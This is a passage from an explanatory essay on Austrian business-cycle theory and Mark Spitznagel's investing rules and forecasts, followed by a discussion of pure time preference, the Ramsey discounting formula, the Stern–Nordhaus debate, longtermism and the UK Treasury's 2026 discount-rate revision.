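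The ten-year project above avoids this problem because it has one cost followed by one payment, and a lower rate always favours later payments. Few real projects are so simple, but such reversals seem to be rare. Han and Schefold (2006), in *An Empirical Investigation of Paradoxes*, compared production techniques using data from industrial countries and found one case of a technique returning in this way, with related anomalies in under 4 per cent of the cases they tested.

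Part of the Austrian theory therefore survives Samuelson's example. An interest rate that saving does not support can still lead firms to choose methods they would otherwise reject, but these will not necessarily be the longer ones.

### Why firms do not see the bust coming

A firm that expects the rate to return to 6 per cent can calculate that it will owe 174 and receive 163. In *Why the Austrians Are Wrong about Depressions* (1988), Gordon Tullock accepted that low rates might fool businessmen once or twice, but thought they would learn to allow for the central bank's behaviour.

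Austrians reply that nobody can observe the rate that saving alone would support, because the central bank influences the market in which it would appear. Anthony Carilli and Gregory Dempster gave another answer in *Expectations in Austrian Business Cycle Theory* (2001). Even a firm that foresees the bust may borrow and hope to get out in time, because if it refuses cheap credit, its rivals will take the credit and its customers.

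Competition of this kind could explain why a bank keeps lending or a fund manager keeps buying shares, since they can often sell the loans or shares before the bust. It explains less well why a firm would build a factory, because the owner can get out of a half-built one only by selling it, and a buyer who also foresees the bust won't pay much.

The argument about knowledge is hard to reconcile with Spitznagel's view that the crashes of the past century were highly foreseeable from a ratio anyone can look up. If he is right, ignorance is a poor excuse for the firms that failed. He would have to answer that people could know but cannot bear to wait, as when clients leave a fund that loses money for five years even if it is right in the sixth. That is plausible for professional investors, but a business owner risking bankruptcy has more reason to heed the warning.

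Spitznagel's profits have been used as evidence in this debate. In an exchange reproduced by Econlib (2015), the Austrian economist Robert Murphy, a consultant on the book, recalled a critic telling him that he ought to be rich if he knew the Federal Reserve was driving the stock market. Murphy pointed to Spitznagel, who had made a fortune from the two previous crashes. But put options pay out whatever causes the crash, so those profits do not show that the Austrian explanation is correct.

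### Evidence from past business cycles

James Keeler, in *Empirical Evidence on the Austrian Business Cycle Theory* (2001), examined quarterly data for eight American business cycles between 1950 and 1991. He found that monetary changes altered short-term interest rates relative to long-term ones, and that output then shifted between industries, much as the theory predicts. But eight cycles is a small sample, and most other theories also predict that cheap credit will favour construction and machinery.

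A more demanding test is whether early stages of production expand relative to later ones. In *The Empirical Relevance of the Mises-Hayek Theory of the Trade Cycle*, Lester and Wolff (2013) used a statistical model to trace how prices and output at different stages respond to an unexpected change in monetary policy. They found little support for the Austrian pattern.

If booms create the waste that busts clear away, larger booms should lead to larger busts. Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson (2019), in *A Plucking Model of Business Cycles*, tested this using American unemployment since 1948. The size of an expansion did not predict the size of the next recession. The size of a recession did strongly predict the size of the next expansion, with each extra percentage point rise in unemployment followed by a fall of about one extra point. An Austrian can object that falling unemployment measures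 how far the economy has recovered, not how much was borrowed for bad projects.

In *When Credit Bites Back* (2013), Jordà, Schularick and Taylor studied about 200 recessions in 14 advanced economies from 1870 to 2008 and found that expansions with faster credit growth led to deeper recessions and slower recoveries. This fits the Austrian suspicion of credit booms, but it also fits theories in which households and banks take on too much debt without anyone misjudging how long production should take.

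The causes of particular booms are also in dispute. RealClearMarkets' *Government Intervention Is the Only Black Swan* (2013), an otherwise admiring review of the book, doubts that easy money caused the American boom of the 1920s, because prices fell by 1.1 per cent a year from 1921 to 1930, and notes that house prices boomed in the 1970s while interest rates were rising. Neither fact rules out easy money as a cause. Rising productivity can lower prices even when credit is growing too fast, and a borrower in the 1970s who paid 9 per cent while prices rose by 10 per cent was still borrowing cheaply.

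### The two investing rules

Spitznagel's first rule concerns when to own shares. He measures distortion in their prices with the Misesian Stationarity index, his name for what economists call the equity Q ratio. It is the total market value of American companies' shares divided by the companies' net worth, which is the replacement cost of their assets minus their debts. If investors pay 150 for debt-free companies that would cost 100 to build, the index is 1.5. Spitznagel takes a figure well above 1 as a sign that monetary policy has inflated prices.

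*The Dao of Capital* describes two ways an investor can respond to a high index. The simpler one is to sell shares and wait for the index to fall. In a test summarised by McKinney (2014), Spitznagel's hypothetical investor sold all shares when the index rose above 1.6, held US Treasury bills, and bought again when it fell below 0.7. From 1900 to 2012 this strategy beat the S&P 500 by more than 2 percentage points a year. The other response is to keep the shares and buy two-month put options that pay only after a large fall in share prices. When the index started the year in the top quarter of its historical range, the hedged portfolio beat the unhedged one by about 4 percentage points. This advantage faded at lower index levels.

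The second rule is to choose companies with a high return on invested capital, meaning operating profit before interest and tax as a share of the capital needed to earn it. The companies must also have a low "Faustmann ratio", the market value of a company's shares divided by its net worth. A firm that earns 40 on invested capital of 50 has a return of 80 per cent. If it also has 5 in cash and 10 in debt, its net worth is 45, and a market value of 90 gives a Faustmann ratio of 2.

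Spitznagel calls firms with very high returns on capital "Siegfrieds", after the dragon-slayer of German legend. He studied firms with returns of 75 per cent or more and found that those returns tended to stay high over ten years. McKinney reports that the Siegfrieds' shares returned an average of 25 per cent a year between 1978 and 2012, against 11 per cent for the S&P 500.

It is doubtful whether this rule selects roundabout firms. A firm with a high return on capital needs little capital for what it earns, perhaps because it has a strong brand or lacks competitors. Investing by the Books (2015) likens the method to the investor Joel Greenblatt's "Magic Formula", which also selects cheap shares in firms with high returns on capital but uses no Austrian theory.

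### How much the tests prove

High values of the index have usually come before poor returns. The Felder Report, an investor's blog, describes how Spitznagel sorted history into four groups by the level of the index. He found that the highest group had the lowest later returns and the deepest falls. But an investor in 1930 could not have known where the boundaries of those groups would lie in 2012. Al Genubi (2024) started a discussion of the rule, *Mises Stationarity Index*, in which the trader James Goldcamp asked whether the groups used the entire history. Goldcamp also worried about missing good years before discovering that a slow rule was flawed. The index takes decades to move from 0.7 to 1.6 and back, so even 112 years provide few separate trials.

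The thresholds do not come from the theory either. One would expect share prices to return to the replacement cost of companies, an index of 1, but in two earlier papers that Greenbackd summarises, Spitznagel found an average of about 0.7. He suggested that official figures overstate what companies' assets are worth. Another problem is that the hedged test relies on assumed put prices for crashes before 1983, when exchanges began trading options on the S&P 500.

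Even a perfect record for the index would not show that central banks cause crashes. The index contains no interest rate, and Greenbackd lists 1906 among the index's past peaks, seven years before the Federal Reserve was founded. High prices will tend to come before low returns if investors sometimes become too optimistic, whatever the reason.

As for the Siegfrieds, a dollar growing at 25 per cent a year for 35 years becomes about $2,500, and at 11 per cent it becomes $39. The gap is so large that one has to ask how much anyone could have invested in these shares without driving up their prices. The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin, whose research GuruFocus quotes, finds that returns on capital tend strongly to move back towards the average and are more random than most analysts realise. Some very high returns also reflect accounting, because firms usually record spending on software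 or research as a cost rather than as capital. According to Eaton Vance, correcting for this brings extreme returns closer to the average.

### Forecasts and results since 2013

In the book, Spitznagel wrote that investors "must absolutely expect" a severe and imminent crash, and he told Cendrowski that the S&P 500 could lose well over 40 per cent. The index stood at 1,552 in March 2013 and at about 5,880 at the end of 2024. Its largest fall in between was 34 per cent, in early 2020, but it stayed above 2,200, so someone who sold in 2013 and held Treasury bills never had a chance to buy back more cheaply.

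It is unclear whether the first rule told people to sell. McKinney thought the signal to sell had already come by 2012. But Greenbackd, using figures from the research firm Smithers & Co., put the ratio at 1.05 in March 2013, far below 1.6. Two years later it was about 1.1, its highest since the dot-com bubble, according to a Bloomberg report that Slashdot's *Stock Market Valuation Exceeds Its Components' Actual Value* summarises. On those figures, an investor who already owned shares would have kept them. An investor who had waited in Treasury bills since the dot-com bubble might have bought in March 2009, when the ratio came very close to 0.7, or might have stayed out because it did not quite reach that level.

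Hedging has done better than selling. Universa was among the big winners of the 2020 crash, and its clients had kept their shares during the long rise before it. Dubach reports in *Long Volatility Premium* that a portfolio with 3.3 per cent in Universa and the rest in the S&P 500 grew by 12.3 per cent a year over ten years and beat the index. Results like this depend heavily on whether the chosen years include a crash. Conditions for the second rule were mixed. Highly profitable companies did well after 2013, but shares that were cheap relative to net worth lagged the market for much of the following decade.

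Spitznagel's more recent forecasts combine short-term optimism with warnings of disaster. In August 2024 he told Fortune (2024) that he would be surprised if the United States were not in recession by the end of the year, but no recession came. When shares fell in the spring of 2025, he said that this was not the bubble bursting. Fortune (2025) noted that he had been bullish since 2022 while still expecting a severe crash.

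In early 2026 Spitznagel told Business Insider by email that a final surge in share prices would probably peak in the months ahead, before the worst crash since 1929 (quoted in Briefly's *'Black Swan' fund chief Mark Spitznagel predicts stocks will explode higher*). He said he was a big believer in AI but thought that bubbles produce hype whatever the merits of the underlying idea. He also expected gold to fall along with shares.

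That September the crash had not yet happened. According to Eastmoney's *知名黑天鹅基金创始人预言* (2026), Spitznagel predicted one more wild rise and then, perhaps soon, a bigger crash than any in our lifetimes, because the interest-rate increases of 2022 and 2023 had not yet had their full effect. Such a forecast is hard to refute, since each further rise in prices can count as part of the final surge. Getting the date wrong does less harm to an investor who holds both shares and put options than to one who sells everything.

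## Pure time preference and the moral weight of future people

Fisher and Mises wrote about how people trade their own present against their own future. If the spendthrift on the hard-tack island eats too fast, he goes hungry himself. But when governments decide how much to spend on flood defences or on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, many of the people who benefit will be born after everyone who paid has died. Governments therefore have to decide how much those people's well-being should count.

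Economists express the answer as a rate of pure time preference, δ, the yearly percentage by which well-being itself counts for less merely because it comes later. Despite the name, δ has little to do with the Austrians' pure time preference theory of interest. "Pure" means leaving aside every other reason to value later things less, such as expecting to be richer or doubting that those things will arrive. Someone could accept Mises's law of time preference and still think that δ should be zero, because the law concerns how people choose for themselves.

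### The Ramsey formula

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out how much a country should save in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Economists later used his work to derive a formula for r, the discount rate on consumption. In *Discounting for Public Policy*, Greaves (2017) derives this formula by imagining a planner who adds up everyone's well-being in each year, discounts each year's total at the rate δ, and looks for changes that raise the sum of the discounted totals.

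Suppose the planner takes one unit of consumption from people this year in order to give people more next year. A unit next year adds less to the sum, partly because next year's well-being counts δ less. People will also be richer by g, the growth rate of consumption, so an extra unit does less for them. How much less depends on η. If consumption rises by 1 per cent, the benefit of an extra unit falls by η per cent. When η is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much from an extra pound, and when η is 2, a quarter as much. Adding the two reductions gives the Ramsey formula:

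r = δ + ηg

A project must return at least r to be worth the sacrifice. With δ at 0.5 per cent, η at 1 and growth at 2 per cent, r is 2.5 per cent.

Interest can therefore be positive when δ is zero. For the man with $100,000 who cared equally about every year, η was 2 and spending grew by 2 per cent a year, so r was 4 per cent, which is what his savings earned. If his spending were going to shrink by 1 per cent a year instead, r would be −2 per cent, and he would be willing to store goods that lost 1 per cent of their value each year.

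### Stern against Nordhaus

In a 2006 review for the UK government, the British economist Nicholas Stern recommended large and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The American economist William Nordhaus wanted to start slowly and cut more later. Greaves traces this disagreement almost entirely to their discount rates. The table shows what $1 million of climate damage in 100 years is worth today using each man's figures, and using Nordhaus's figures with Stern's δ.

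| | δ | η | g | r | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |
| Nordhaus with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18,000 |

Only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates come from δ. The rest come from Nordhaus's assumptions that people would get richer faster and that an extra dollar would then help them much less. If Nordhaus adopted Stern's δ, he would value the damage almost four times as highly, but his figure would still be less than a tenth of Stern's.

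The discount rate for well-being, unlike the rate for money, depends only on δ, not on η or g. Well-being 500 years from now counts as much as today's if δ is zero, 0.61 times as much if δ is 0.1 per cent, and 0.0006 times as much if δ is 1.5 per cent. At 1.5 per cent, preventing one death today is worth as much as preventing about 1,710 deaths 500 years from now, or about 3 million deaths 1,000 years from now.

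### The case for zero

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of imagination, which Böhm-Bawerk had also listed among the causes of underestimating the future. A commenter on the forum post *On Frank Ramsey, the first explicit longtermist* notes that the economist Arthur Pigou had made the same criticism eight years earlier, writing that "our telescopic faculty is defective".

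Ramsey may not have held this view consistently. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek quote another passage, in which he said he saw the world in perspective, with distant things small. He added that everything would die one day, but that the "present value at compound discount" of this "is almost nothing".

Nordhaus attributed Stern's low δ to the British utilitarian tradition, but opponents of utilitarianism such as John Rawls have also rejected pure time preference, as Andreas Mogensen (2019) notes in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*. The basic argument appeals to impartiality. A headache hurts as much in one year as another, so its date gives no reason to care less about it.

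Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen defended a zero rate in a 1992 essay. One of Cowen's arguments concerns a person who could live either in this century or in the next. Suppose her life would go slightly better in the next century, and the difference would affect nobody else. It seems obviously better for her to live then, yet with a positive δ her later life may count for less. A frozen embryo would make such a case possible, because the same person could be born in either century.

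Greaves adds a problem about the past. If δ is 1.5 per cent and applies to past years too, a death 200 years ago was almost twenty times as bad as the same death today. If it applies only to the future, people's judgments change as time passes. In her example, Ben enjoys every doughnut equally but counts future ones 60 per cent less for each day he has to wait. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he weighs both days equally, so he regrets his choice, and he could have foreseen this on Monday. Greaves considers such regret less serious than making a plan one knows one will abandon.

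### Whether people's own discounting should count

Nordhaus argued that r can be observed in markets without moral philosophy, and he accused Stern of taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner". He put the return on investment at about 6 per cent after inflation. Even if r were only 4 per cent, Stern's own values for η and g would imply a δ of 2.7 per cent.

Part of this argument is that money spent on one project could earn more in another. If a sea wall returns 3 per cent and factories return 6 per cent, future people would gain more from the factories. Greaves accepts this, but only if the money would otherwise go into factories. If people would otherwise spend it on themselves, the sea wall is worth building whenever r is below 3 per cent. Market returns also leave out harm to third parties, including damage from the factories' emissions. Market returns help a government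 choose between investments, but they don't show how much it should care about the people who will benefit.

The other part is about democracy. Someone who discounts the future by taking a holiday now instead of saving for a better one is trading only his own pleasures, and he hasn't voted to count his great-grandchildren for less. A government that ignores such discounting therefore isn't necessarily overruling him. If it applied the 33 per cent discount rate found in experiments to other people's lives, it would rather save one person today than 1,000 people in 25 years, which few voters would support.

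Economists also disagree about whom a government should serve. Stephen Marglin thought that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of people alive now, while Pigou regarded it as a trustee for the unborn as well. Even if Marglin is right, voters still have to decide how much weight to give future people, and arguments like Stern's are meant to help them decide.

### How much people would have to save

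Another objection is that a zero δ would require enormous sacrifices. The American economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that people would have to save at least two thirds of their income, which he called "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

A simple model shows where this number comes from. Suppose capital always earns 4 per cent, however much of it there is, and people save a fixed share of their income. If they save half, their capital and consumption both grow by 2 per cent a year. On the best plan, r equals the 4 per cent return, since otherwise people could do better by saving a little more or less. When δ is zero, r is η times the growth rate, and the growth rate is the saving share times 4 per cent. The best saving share is therefore 1/η, or two thirds when η is 1.5. For other values, the best shares are:

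| | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | no best plan | 66.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| δ = 0.1% | 97.5% | 65.0% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| δ = 1.5% | 62.5% | 41.7% | 31.3% | 20.8% |

In one model, Stern's values of δ and η imply saving 97.5 per cent of income. This objection to his values is weaker than it looks, because a higher η reduces saving as effectively as a higher δ, and Nordhaus's δ still leaves the share above 40 per cent when η is 1.5. The model also leaves out technical progress, which makes later generations richer without any saving, and assumes that returns never fall.

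Parfit and Cowen replied more generally that we can believe future well-being matters as much as ours without being committed to maximising the total, just as we can believe strangers matter as much as our friends without being committed to giving everything away. Greaves thinks the complaint about sacrifice is stronger here than in the case of global poverty, because the sacrifices would benefit people richer than us. This difference in wealth is a good reason for poorer generations to do less for richer ones, but ηg already accounts for it. A positive δ would also discount the well-being of future people whom a disaster had left much poorer than us.

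Some economists adopt a positive δ because well-being added up over an endless future may have no finite total. The economist Partha Dasgupta replied that any positive δ, however small, would solve this problem.

### Favouring people close to us

Most people think it is permissible for parents to care more about their own children than about strangers. Perhaps it is likewise permissible for a generation to care more about its children than about remote descendants. Philosophers have usually ignored this possibility. J. Paul Kelleher, whose work Mogensen discusses, thinks this is because they misread economists as using the planner's sum to measure how good the world is from an impartial point of view. According to Kelleher, economists kept Ramsey's mathematics but not necessarily his utilitarianism, so the sum can also reflect a society's special ties.

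If Kelleher is right, the objection that a person's date of birth cannot lower their moral status is not enough to rule out pure time preference. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about other people without thinking that they have a lower moral status. But an economist who defends the discount as this kind of partiality has to say which ties justify it and whether they weaken over time at the chosen rate.

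Parfit had argued that kinship cannot justify a constant δ. We owe some concern even to complete strangers, and we should not care less about our own descendants than about them. The extra weight we give to relatives can therefore fade only to the level we give strangers, after which δ must be zero. Mogensen agrees, arguing that counting people in 500 years at 1/1,710 of our own weight would be acceptable only if we also put one of ourselves ahead of 1,710 strangers alive today, which he finds excessive. He suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500, which a constant rate of 1.5 per cent passes after some 420 years.

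People in rich countries are related neither to today's poor in other countries nor to the future poor there, so kinship also seems to give them no reason to prefer the first group. Mogensen replies that climate policy is a decision for humanity as a whole. He imagines two mothers who, only by working together, can save two of three drowning people. Two of the three are their children, one each, and the third is a stranger to both. Together the mothers have most reason to save the two children, although neither has any reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger. In the same way, everyone alive today may together have reason to favour the next generation, which consists entirely of their children.

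Billions of people who never decide anything together may not be able to share reasons as two mothers can, and Mogensen leaves that question open. Even if they can, his argument supports only a δ that declines to zero.

### The risk of extinction

Stern thought that well-being matters equally whenever it occurs. His δ of 0.1 per cent allows for the chance that humanity will die out in any given year for reasons unrelated to climate change. At that rate, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century and a 61 per cent chance of surviving 500 years. Someone who rejects pure time preference can accept this discount because it is for risk, like the deduction for doubtful payment that Böhm-Bawerk kept out of his theory of interest.

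Beard and Kaczmarek stress that the allowance should cover only risks that the decision cannot change. A government considering a system to deflect asteroids should not discount the system's benefits for the risk of an asteroid strike, because the system is meant to remove that risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that acknowledging the risk of extinction may discourage people from preventing it. In their model, someone who cares only about himself discounts the future by the combined risk of his own death and human extinction. If those yearly risks are 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, he discounts at about 1.1 per cent. Someone who cares about his whole family line discounts at only 0.1 per cent if births replace deaths, because the line can survive his death but not extinction. If he learns that extinction is more likely than he thought, he becomes more impatient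 and less willing to invest in anything long-term, including prevention.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the risk. This is a large exception, since lowering the risk is the purpose of prevention. Part of the paradox remains, though. With a constant yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more years, so averting a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction this year adds about one expected year. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, humanity can expect only about 100 more years, and averting the same chance adds about five weeks. We cannot tell from a model whether people who worry about extinction actually save less.

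### What longtermism needs besides a low δ

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority of our time. It needs a low δ, because a high one gives the far future almost no weight. With δ at 1.5 per cent, an endless future in which every year is as good as this one counts for no more than about 67 such years undiscounted.

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, note that the argument also requires a great many future people. They cite an estimate of 10,000 for every person alive today, even if humanity never leaves Earth. At that ratio, Mogensen's discount makes little difference, since future people who each counted for 1/500 of a present person would still outweigh the present generation twenty to one.

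We must also be able to affect future people's lives predictably. Most effects of our actions fade or become impossible to trace, so longtermists look for ones that last. Extinction is the clearest case because it is permanent. Schmidt and Barrett add changes to institutions, which can persist for centuries, as the American constitution has.

The case for preventing extinction also depends on whether it is better for more happy people to exist. Some philosophers think it isn't, and that extinction would be bad only for those alive at the time. They could set δ at zero and still think nothing is lost if later generations never exist. The case for improving the lives of people who will exist anyway does not depend on this question.

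Finally, if the risk of extinction stays high, preventing it this year gains little, because something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards. Longtermists who think in millions of years therefore rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will become very low if we survive the next century or so. Suppose the yearly risk stays at 0.1 per cent for a century and then falls to one in a million. Averting a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction this year then saves about 900 expected years, compared with about one if the risk never falls. Schmidt and Barrett regard this hypothesis as controversial and find it easier to defend a longtermism limited to the next few thousand years.

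Some reasons to prevent extinction do not depend on longtermist premises. A yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent means about 8 million expected deaths a year among people alive now, whatever the value of δ.

### Surveys and official rates

Experts disagree about δ, but most favour low values. Moritz Drupp and colleagues published a survey of about 200 economists in 2018, in which the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 per cent and the mean was 1.1 per cent.

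The average person appears to be less patient than economists in rich countries, according to *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (Dong, Tol and Wang, 2025), which used survey answers from 79,273 people in 76 countries. But the survey asked about trade-offs in people's own lives, mostly between today and a year from now, and did not ask how much future generations should count. To turn the survey answers into values of δ, Dong and colleagues matched their spread to that of the economists' answers, assuming that people who are impatient for themselves are also impatient on behalf of society.

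Disagreement about the discount rate may be a reason to use a lower rate for the distant future. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed averaging the weights that different rates give future benefits instead of averaging the rates. If rates of 1 and 5 per cent are equally likely to be right, a benefit in 100 years should count for either 0.37 or 0.008 of its value, and the average is 0.19. A single rate of about 1.7 per cent, far below the average rate of 3 per cent, gives the same weight. Over longer periods, this single rate falls towards 1 per cent. According to Greaves, most economists now accept something like this conclusion, though they disagree about why it holds.

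The UK Treasury has used declining discount rates since 2003. Until this year, the starting rate was 3.5 per cent, based on a δ of 0.5 per cent, an η of 1, growth of 2 per cent and an additional 1 per cent for catastrophic and other risks. According to HM Treasury, the rate fell to 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5 per cent after that.

Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended a starting rate of 3 per cent in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury. They lowered expected growth to 1.5 per cent, raised η to 1.25 and subtracted half a percentage point for the possibility of economic disasters. After comparing the result with government bond yields and other evidence, they settled on 2 per cent, then added 1 percentage point because most public projects pay off best when the country is already doing well. For projects that help most in a disaster, such as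 preparing for pandemics, they recommended 1.5 per cent.

The Treasury announced on 4 September 2026 that it would lower its discount rate (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). The new headline rate is 3 per cent (University of York, 2026). A benefit of £1 million in 30 years is now worth £412,000 in a government appraisal, up from £356,000.

None of this change came from δ. Freeman and Groom considered both zero and 0.5 per cent plausible and kept 0.5 per cent, at which the well-being of people living in 125 years counts for just over half as much as ours. They also advised the Treasury to stop repeating its calculations with δ at zero for very long projects. Instead, officials would publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each period, so that people could debate separately whether a project is fair to later generations.
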